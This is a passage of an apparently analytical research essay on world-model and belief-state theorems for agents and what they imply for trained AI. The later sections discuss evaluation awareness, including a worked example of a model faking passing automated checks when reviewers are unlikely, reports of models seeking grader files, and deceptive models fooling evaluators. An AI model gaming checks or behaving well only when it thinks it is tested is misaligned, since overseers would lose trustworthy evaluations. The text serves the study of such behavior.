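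The result fails if the goals refer only to observations. Cifuentes gives the case in which all states produce the same observation, so an optimal agent needs to know nothing about the transitions. Which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases is an open problem. Nayebi describes the general difficulty that different hidden dynamics can lead to the same observable behavior on every goal of limited depth, so low regret is not enough to distinguish them. Nayebi's results for partial observability therefore concern predictions of future observations and the distinctions an agent's memory must keep, not hidden transitions.

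Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also focus on observations. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its future observations. They assume that the environment can be reset after each episode, which lets an observer recreate a history and query the agent again at the same point.

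Recreating an exact history by chance is slow. In the five-signal game, one order of three A-signals and two B-signals comes up in about 2.2% of games. All ten orders lead to the same belief, and together they come up in 22% of games. With 21 signals, 11 of them for A, there are 352,716 orders. Goyal and Yadav let the observer accept any history whose belief is close to the target. They report that this adds only a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. The belief-state theorem explains why this shortcut is possible, since histories that lead to the same belief justify the same predictions. But the observer uses the belief here, and the agent need not store it.

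| Result | What the agent sees | Assumption about performance | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | The state | Limited failure rate on every goal, no randomizing | Transition probabilities |
| Nayebi, fully observed case | The state | Low average regret on the either-or goals | Transition probabilities, on average |
| Cifuentes | Possibly nothing | Failure rate below one half on goals about hidden states | Transition probabilities between hidden states |
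| Goyal and Yadav | Observations, with resets | Optimal on a rich class of goals | Predictions of observations |

### Transitions and causes

The work on goals followed a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that must adapt to changes in their environment instead of to new goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they proved that an agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables affect which others.

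Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a fan and a rattling noise always start and stop together within a single time step. An agent that has the transition probabilities knows how its actions affect the pair and can plan for any goal, but it cannot tell from them whether the fan causes the rattle or the rattle drives the fan. It needs to know this only if something outside its usual environment interferes with one of the two, such as a person who silences the rattle by hand.

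Nayebi places these results on Judea Pearl's ladder of causal knowledge, which runs from observed associations through the effects of interventions to counterfactuals, or what would have happened if one had acted differently. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the recovered transition probabilities describe the effects of interventions, but they do not determine counterfactuals. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a lamp lights, and the agent can use a switch. In one world the switch does nothing, and in another it reverses the coin's result. In both worlds the lamp lights half the time whether or not the agent uses the switch, so no set of goals about transitions could distinguish them. But if the agent left the switch alone and the lamp lit, using the switch would have made no difference in the first world and would have left the lamp dark in the second.

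### Brooks's view and the scope of the theorem

The best-known statement of the opposing view is Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can come from loops of perception and action without explicit internal representation. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the success of agents trained without explicit models largely supports this, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models anyway.

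An agent that can look at its surroundings whenever it needs to doesn't have to store their current state, so perception can replace a belief. Perception can't replace a world model's transition probabilities in the same way, because an agent can't perceive the outcome of 50 attempts it hasn't made. An agent that could experiment before committing wouldn't need this information in advance, but the either-or goals rule that out because the first action is already a commitment. Brooks's view therefore seems right about many problems in which an agent can try things and correct its mistakes, but wrong about problems in which it has to choose well the first time.

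The two positions are also compatible on one reading, because Brooks denies the need for explicit representations, while the theorem concerns only information that an observer can extract from behavior. If a robot made entirely of reactive rules were competent on the diagnostic goals, those rules would jointly encode the transition probabilities.

One conclusion Richens and colleagues draw seems too strong. They write that the theorem removes a key motivation for training agents without models and favors architectures with explicit ones. The theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent must acquire the information in a world model, but not that learning an explicit model is a better way to acquire it, since training on goals alone might produce the same policy. Their point that building such an agent is at least as hard as learning the transition probabilities is sounder, because anyone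 who had the agent could extract the probabilities from it.

Another objection is that nobody can check the premise, because the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible agent, whose performance can't be calculated without the probabilities the observer is trying to find. Success rates partly answer this objection for the either-or goals. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an agent that succeeds with probability v has a failure rate of at most 1 − v. An optimal agent succeeds at least half the time on these goals, so measuring its success can establish a failure rate of at most one half without any knowledge of P. At depth 101 with P = 0.5, that gives an error bound of 0.1. But an observer who watches all those attempts could simply count how often the transition occurs. The extraction procedure is most useful when there are other reasons to think the agent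 is competent and getting a choice from it is easier than letting it act.

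## The argument from belief sufficiency to claims about trained AI

The extraction procedure assumes that the agent is competent. A more ambitious argument uses the belief-state theorem to support claims about what training produces inside a network.

### How people make the argument

Few people write the whole argument out. Put together, it runs like this:

- The system acts on incomplete information about the world.
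- Optimal behavior on incomplete information depends on the past only through the posterior.
- Training selects systems that behave almost optimally on a broad range of tasks.
- Therefore the trained system holds a posterior and updates it, or at least contains a model of its world.

Wentworth makes a strong version of the argument in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), where he uses his two-stage theorem to predict what an optimization process will produce. If the process favors good performance and small memories, and the later games vary enough, then "the system's internal structure includes an explicit Bayesian world model". The word "explicit" goes beyond the proof, which shows that memory states match posteriors one to one. A running count of signals would meet that condition. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized the theorem more loosely, as describing scenarios in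 which agents learn an internal world model. Nayebi writes that low average regret "forces" predictive internal state, but limits the claim to the tasks on which the agent has low regret.

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle. *Our Writings*, a list of posts by the Dovetail group, gives the usual statement that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment in its internal structure, but adds that every word of it needs a footnote. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* says the principle has a better notion of a model than the good regulator theorem, because the controller has to reflect how the environment evolves as well as its present state. The post still considers that notion flawed and finds the principle unsuited to proving that a system has the structure of an agent.

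### Wentworth's programme

Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a research programme to better support arguments of this kind. He asks what an agent's "type signature" is, borrowing a programming term for the types of a function's inputs and outputs. For an agent, this means the data structures that can represent its goals and world model, how these parts connect to each other and to the environment, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. A selection theorem identifies the type signatures that evolution, machine learning or competition for profit will favor across a broad class of environments.

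The Kelly criterion, one of his examples, is a theorem about selection in the literal sense. Suppose many bettors bet on A at even money, round after round, and A comes up with probability 0.7 each time. Each bettor always stakes the same share f of current wealth. In the long run, the logarithm of a bettor's wealth grows per round by

0.7 ln(1 + f) + 0.3 ln(1 − f)

Wealth typically grows fastest, by 8.6% per round, for bettors who stake a fraction f = 0.4 of it. Bettors who stake 0.9 have a higher expected wealth, but they typically lose 21% per round. After enough rounds, the bettors who stake 0.4 hold nearly all the money. An observer can calculate the probability of winning from their stake, since (1 + 0.4)/2 is 0.7. But a bettor with a fixed habit of staking 0.4 does as well as one who calculated it, so the selection process does not distinguish between them.

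Selection may also produce a system without a single set of beliefs. Coherence theorems imply, roughly, that an agent nobody can exploit through a series of bets acts as if it maximized expected utility under one probability distribution. In a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth describes looking for the utility function of a financial market, which is very hard to exploit. He found that economists had already proved that a market need not have one. The prices at which a market will trade depend on which traders hold the wealth, and therefore on the path of earlier trades. He now thinks such systems are better described as committees of utility maximizers, and he expects that the members can have different world models. If trained networks are like this, they may have no single posterior for a researcher to find.

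The comments on Wentworth's proposal raise several doubts that apply to beliefs as well as goals. Charlie Steiner asked what stops him from modeling human beliefs sometimes as propositions, sometimes as probabilities, and sometimes as a set of contexts with transitions. Wentworth answered that the system itself restricts the choice. A description that reports one best guess and a margin of error is misleading if the system's distribution has two separate peaks. Steiner expected people to choose descriptions mainly to suit their own needs. He also pointed out that a designer can label some parameters "world model" and others "preferences", but what the parameters contain after training need not match the labels.

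Shah does not expect any theorem to derive catastrophe from an agent's intelligence alone, because coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as the existence of a money-like resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. The argument from belief sufficiency also needs a further assumption, that the tasks are varied.

A reviewer writing as DragonGod called the programme the most promising of its kind, but doubted that "agent" is the right category, since the base versions of large language models (trained only to predict text) are powerful without fitting the usual idea of an agent. This objection weakens the claim about beliefs less than it weakens claims about goals, because the pressure to keep beliefs distinct is strongest in prediction. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, remarked a couple of years later that little research had followed. That has changed somewhat with theorems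 by Richens and Everitt and by Nayebi.

### From behavior to structure

*Behavior versus structure*, also by Dovetail, explains why the programme needs more than behavioral results. The expressions x + x and 2x define the same function by different calculations, and two sorting algorithms can return the same list through different steps. Dovetail argues that the danger from an AI system lies in its internal mechanism, because the mechanism determines what the system will do on untested inputs.

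A common complaint about selection theorems is that they treat the agent as a single node. In the original good regulator theorem, for example, the regulator is one variable in a diagram. The diagram shows no structure inside the regulator, so no theorem about it can describe that structure. Wentworth's two-stage theorem does better by dividing the agent into a memory and a part that chooses. He acknowledges in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* that this division is an assumption, and that the theorem then justifies calling one of the parts the "model".

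A theorem of this kind therefore establishes only as much structure as its diagram contains. To apply it to a network, a researcher has to say which activations are the memory and check that no information bypasses them. This is fairly easy in a recurrent network, but in a transformer no single position's activations are a bottleneck.

Wentworth concedes on AXRP that optimality alone doesn't require much structure. An optimal strategy could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, so that everything in between looks like noise. He expects structure to come from two other properties of the solutions that selection finds. *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) calls an optimum broad if small changes to the parameters reduce performance only slightly, and robust if the same holds for small changes to the environment. Evolution and gradient descent both move by small steps and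 learn from finite samples, so they should favor broad and robust optima. A preference for broad optima probably counts against encryption, since a small change to the encrypting weights without a matching change to the decrypting weights would ruin the result.

One of Wentworth's arguments about what broadness favors seems to have the sign wrong. In an example with two parameters, x and y, performance near the peak drops by ½(ax² + 2cxy + by²), where c measures how much the parameters interact. Wentworth observes that ab − c² is largest when c is zero and concludes that peaks without interaction, and so modular systems, are the broadest. But the area in which performance drops by less than a given amount is proportional to 1/√(ab − c²), so a larger ab − c² means a smaller area. With a and b both equal to 1, the area is 2.3 times as large at c = 0.9 as at c = 0.

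He also argues, independently of this calculation, that if a module has many internal parameters and few connections to the rest of the system, many changes to those parameters leave its output the same. He describes these arguments as hand-wavy. They concern modularity in general, so even if they are right, it does not follow that one of the modules holds a posterior.

A similar gap appears in arguments about AI motives. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, observes that very different hypotheses about what an AI will want have the same justification, which is that an AI with the proposed motive would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards. Likewise, reward alone does not favor an agent that applies Bayes' rule over one that counts signals.

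### Support for each step

People making this argument usually skip two steps, both of which are in the table. The first goes from what the system does to what its memory distinguishes, and the second goes from what its memory distinguishes to what the system computes.

| Step | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts on incomplete information | Observation | The analyst chooses which hidden states to describe |
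| Some optimal policy depends on the past only through the posterior | Theorem | Other optimal policies may not, and a policy that does may need much less than the posterior |
| Training produces near-optimal behavior on broad tasks | Evidence for small problems, assumption for large ones | Nobody can calculate the optimum for a large system's tasks |
| The memory keeps different posteriors apart | Theorem, if the system has a bottleneck and its tasks separate the posteriors | Whether the training tasks separate them |
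| The system computes the posterior or uses it | Evidence from a few small networks | Any general result |

A language model doesn't observe the intentions of the person writing to it, the contents of files it hasn't opened, or the date. An analyst applying the belief-state theorem must first decide which of these to include in the hidden state. The posterior is defined only after that choice, and the theorem holds whether the description has two hidden states or a billion. So the theorem doesn't imply that the system must have beliefs about any particular hidden fact.

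The argument depends most on the step about training. That step has some support, since the LSTMs of Mikulik and colleagues came very close to optimal play, but many of Allchin's reward-trained networks did not. For a system that writes software or answers medical questions, no one knows the best achievable score, so calling it "near-optimal" is usually a guess based on its doing better than other systems.

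Training also rewards the posterior that fits the training conditions. Suppose the state is A in 80% of training games but in only half of the games after training. The best policy in training is to answer "A" whenever at least two of the five signals point to A, which is right 88.1% of the time. After training, the same policy is right 74.9% of the time, while following the majority of signals is right 83.7% of the time. If a system trained this way represents a belief, that belief is wrong after training, and an interpretability researcher who looked for the correct posterior would be looking for numbers the system doesn't represent.

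A language model first learns to predict text and is later trained on reward. The argument that it represents beliefs about a fact is stronger when the fact affects how a text continues than when it matters only to an agent's choices, because prediction requires exact probabilities and reward usually does not.

### Conclusions drawn for safety

People draw three further conclusions about safety: that researchers can find the belief or model in a network, that it resembles human concepts, and that the system uses it to plan.

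Researchers who try to read networks often lack a clear target. In a reply to Shah, Wentworth calls this the main bottleneck in detecting unintended agents inside trained systems, because "we don't even understand what kind-of-thing we're supposed to look for". A theorem that specified the target would be valuable, but the existing theorems specify it only up to recoding. They justify a search without determining which decoder to use, so failing to find a belief with linear decoders is weak evidence that it is absent. Emneby and colleagues showed that a good decoder can also find a belief that the network doesn't use.

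The claim about human concepts rests on what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that many kinds of mind under selection pressure converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they come from the information that remains relevant far away. He has a theorem for the last part. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbors, information matters at a great distance only if the intervening steps conserve it almost perfectly. For example, a gear's rotation speed is relevant throughout a gearbox, but the jostling of its molecules is not. At the time of the interview, the mathematics did not yet cover which agents would use such abstractions.

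His evidence for convergence includes the way babies learn words. The number of possible rules for sorting images into "apple" and "not apple" is astronomically large, yet a baby needs only one or two examples, so learners must start with a strong bias toward certain concepts. A post on Dovetail's *Our Writings* page rejects the hypothesis and argues that cognitive systems converge almost entirely because they are similar to each other, not because of a fact about the world. Babies have similar brains, so their quick learning fits either view.

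The belief-state theorem doesn't determine which concepts a network uses, because the same posterior can be described with different sets of concepts. Suppose the hidden state is A or B and the weather is wet or dry. People would describe the four combinations with the questions "A or B?" and "wet or dry?". One could equally use "A or B?" and "is it either A and wet, or B and dry?". Both pairs of questions identify the same four states, and a probability distribution over those states is the same whichever pair one uses. A network that organized its memory around the second pair could therefore still satisfy the theorem.

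The conclusion about planning corresponds to a type signature that Wentworth borrows from Scott Garrabrant, (A → B) → A, where A is the agent's actions, B is outcomes, and (A → B) is a model that predicts an outcome for each action. The agent takes in the model and outputs an action. Wentworth thinks this is the right basic setup at a high level, and that large agents evolved in complex environments do have an architecture like it. This is a conjecture, and the extraction result of Richens and colleagues does not establish it.

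The best argument that trained AI will represent beliefs internally comes from *Risks From Learned Optimization*, as Wentworth recounts it. A choice settled during training has to work in every environment the system might meet, while a choice left until run time can depend on what the system has observed of its particular environment. The more the right choice varies with such observations, the more training should leave for the system to work out. In the five-signal game, training can settle how to weigh a signal if the reliability is always 0.7. If the reliability changes from game to game and the agent sees practice rounds first, it has to work out the weight while playing. This makes some run-time inference likely for systems that handle very varied tasks. That conclusion is weaker than the claim that these systems contain a separate model that a planner consults, and Wentworth presents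 the full formal argument as work still to do.

### A repaired version

The argument holds up better with the premises that the theorems use:

- The system must carry information forward through a limited channel, such as a recurrent memory or notes that it writes for itself.
- Some of its tasks call for different choices after two different histories, by a clear margin and often enough to affect the average score.
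- The system performs well on those tasks, as measured on those tasks.

Then the system's memory must usually differ between the two histories. This is Nayebi's no-aliasing result, and it implies that the system encodes, in some form, the distinctions that the tasks reward. The result does not require exact optimality, a small memory or a particular architecture.

For a system first trained to predict text, the relevant tasks include forecasts, so the distinctions include many that affect what comes next in a document. This premise is strong for language models because text is so varied, though a transformer may not have to carry the distinctions forward. If the set of tasks is broad enough, the distinctions may approach those of a full posterior over whatever the text reveals. The conclusion then depends on the training data, and researchers can test it experimentally.

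The repaired argument also predicts which distinctions a trained system may lack. If no rewarded task depends on a distinction, training does not favor keeping it. The system may keep it anyway, as the networks of Lambrechts and colleagues kept some irrelevant information, but neither the theorem nor the reward explains why.

### Whether a model must represent that it is in a test

Developers use tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes policies that tie safety protocols to benchmark results and reports research showing that frontier models can tell tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its test results are misleading.

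Belief sufficiency does not imply this awareness. Whether the current conversation is a test is a hidden fact about the model's situation, but, as with the weather, an optimal model does not necessarily need a probability for it. If the rewarded behavior is the same in tests and in use, and the distinction affects nothing else the model has to predict or decide, the model can behave optimally without representing it.

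The distinction does matter if the rewarded behavior differs. Most reward comes during training, so the differences that count are mostly between training episodes. Suppose a model has to write a program that is always checked automatically and, in some episodes, also read by a reviewer. An honest attempt earns the reward 60% of the time. A program that merely fakes passing the checks earns it exactly when nobody reads the code. If q is the probability of a reviewer, faking earns the reward with probability 1 − q, so it does better than an honest attempt whenever q is below 0.4.

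Suppose also that half the episodes contain cues that make q 0.1 and the other half contain cues that make it 0.9. A model that uses the cues fakes in the first case and tries honestly in the second, earning 0.9 and 0.6, for an average of 0.75. A model that ignores them can earn at most 0.6, by always trying honestly, so its normalized regret is at least 20%. Low regret would therefore require the model to distinguish the two kinds of episode, but it would need only one bit to record whether q is above 0.4. It would be tracking whether a reviewer reads the code, which is related to whether it is in a test but not the same.

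If the developers made sure that faking was never advantageous, honesty would be the best choice at every value of q, and the model could ignore the cues without doing worse. Nayebi has a general result that low regret across a mixture of regimes selects for internal state that is sensitive to the regime. The example shows why the regimes have to reward different choices.

A model can also learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use through some other rewarded task. Exam questions, benchmark items and ordinary conversations continue in different ways, so telling them apart helps a network predict text. A network trained on text prediction can therefore learn to recognize many tests, even if no one rewards it for behaving differently in them.

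There is fairly good evidence that models can recognize tests. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, found an average correlation of 0.8 between language models' and humans' labels of scenarios as tests or real use. But the models were asked directly, so this doesn't show that they make the distinction unprompted.

Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* rates of evaluation awareness of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning. In one case, the increase seemed to him to come from training for capability. Models also reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py". One would expect this if knowing about the grading increases a model's reward during training,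 though a comparison between different models can't establish the cause.

Hobbhahn also describes an experiment on whether models act on the distinction. Removing a model's written reasoning about being in a test increased its covert behavior, and inserting such reasoning from another transcript decreased it. So the model's behavior depends to some extent on whether it takes itself to be in a test. But the researchers edited text that the model reads, not its internal activations, so the experiment does not show what the model represents when it writes nothing about tests.

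That case may be becoming more common. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos acted as if aware of a test with no trace of this in its written reasoning, so researchers have to look at the activations. A commenter in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card (a developer's safety report on a model) that describes estimating unspoken awareness with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity. The estimates were very high. But the card warns that the oracle may have worked out the answer itself from related things the model knew, rather than detecting something the model knew, which is the same problem with decoders that the tape recorder next to the five-signal agent poses.

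### Evaluators as regulators

*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* treats the evaluator as the regulator, who should output "pass" when an AI system has some property, such as honesty or a fixed bug, and "fail" otherwise. It argues that evaluators will therefore need increasingly complicated models of the tasks, and eventually a partial model of the AI system itself. A respondent doubts that the theorem is relevant, arguing that hidden properties are hard to measure in any science and that evaluators should measure simple things and validate them extensively.

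The reply seems right about the theorem. An evaluator who only has to choose between "pass" and "fail" needs to track no more than the player of the five-signal game. If each of five checks has a 0.7 probability of correctly indicating whether a model is honest, and both mistakes are equally bad, it is enough to count the checks that indicate honesty and stop at three. The theorem doesn't imply that the evaluator must keep a posterior, much less a simulation of the model.

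The post makes a better point about the reliability of the checks, which the evaluator has to estimate or assume. A check is evidence of honesty only under assumptions about how a model turns beliefs into answers, and those assumptions can fail if the model recognizes the test. Suppose the prior odds are even and the evaluator sees four honest-looking results and one dishonest-looking one. If each check has a reliability of 0.7, the model is honest with probability 0.927. If a dishonest model has an even chance of recognizing the whole test, and produces honest-looking results as often as an honest model when it does, the probability is only 0.65. If it always recognizes the test, the results provide no evidence and the probability stays at 0.5.

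The reply suggests varying the prompt and the setting to see whether the result persists, checking that the model understands its behavior as deceptive, and adding incentives that should change what a deliberately deceptive model does. These experiments directly test the assumption behind the 0.7. The reply also predicts that many tests of a model's tendencies will not be robust, and that evaluators will have to weaken their claims.
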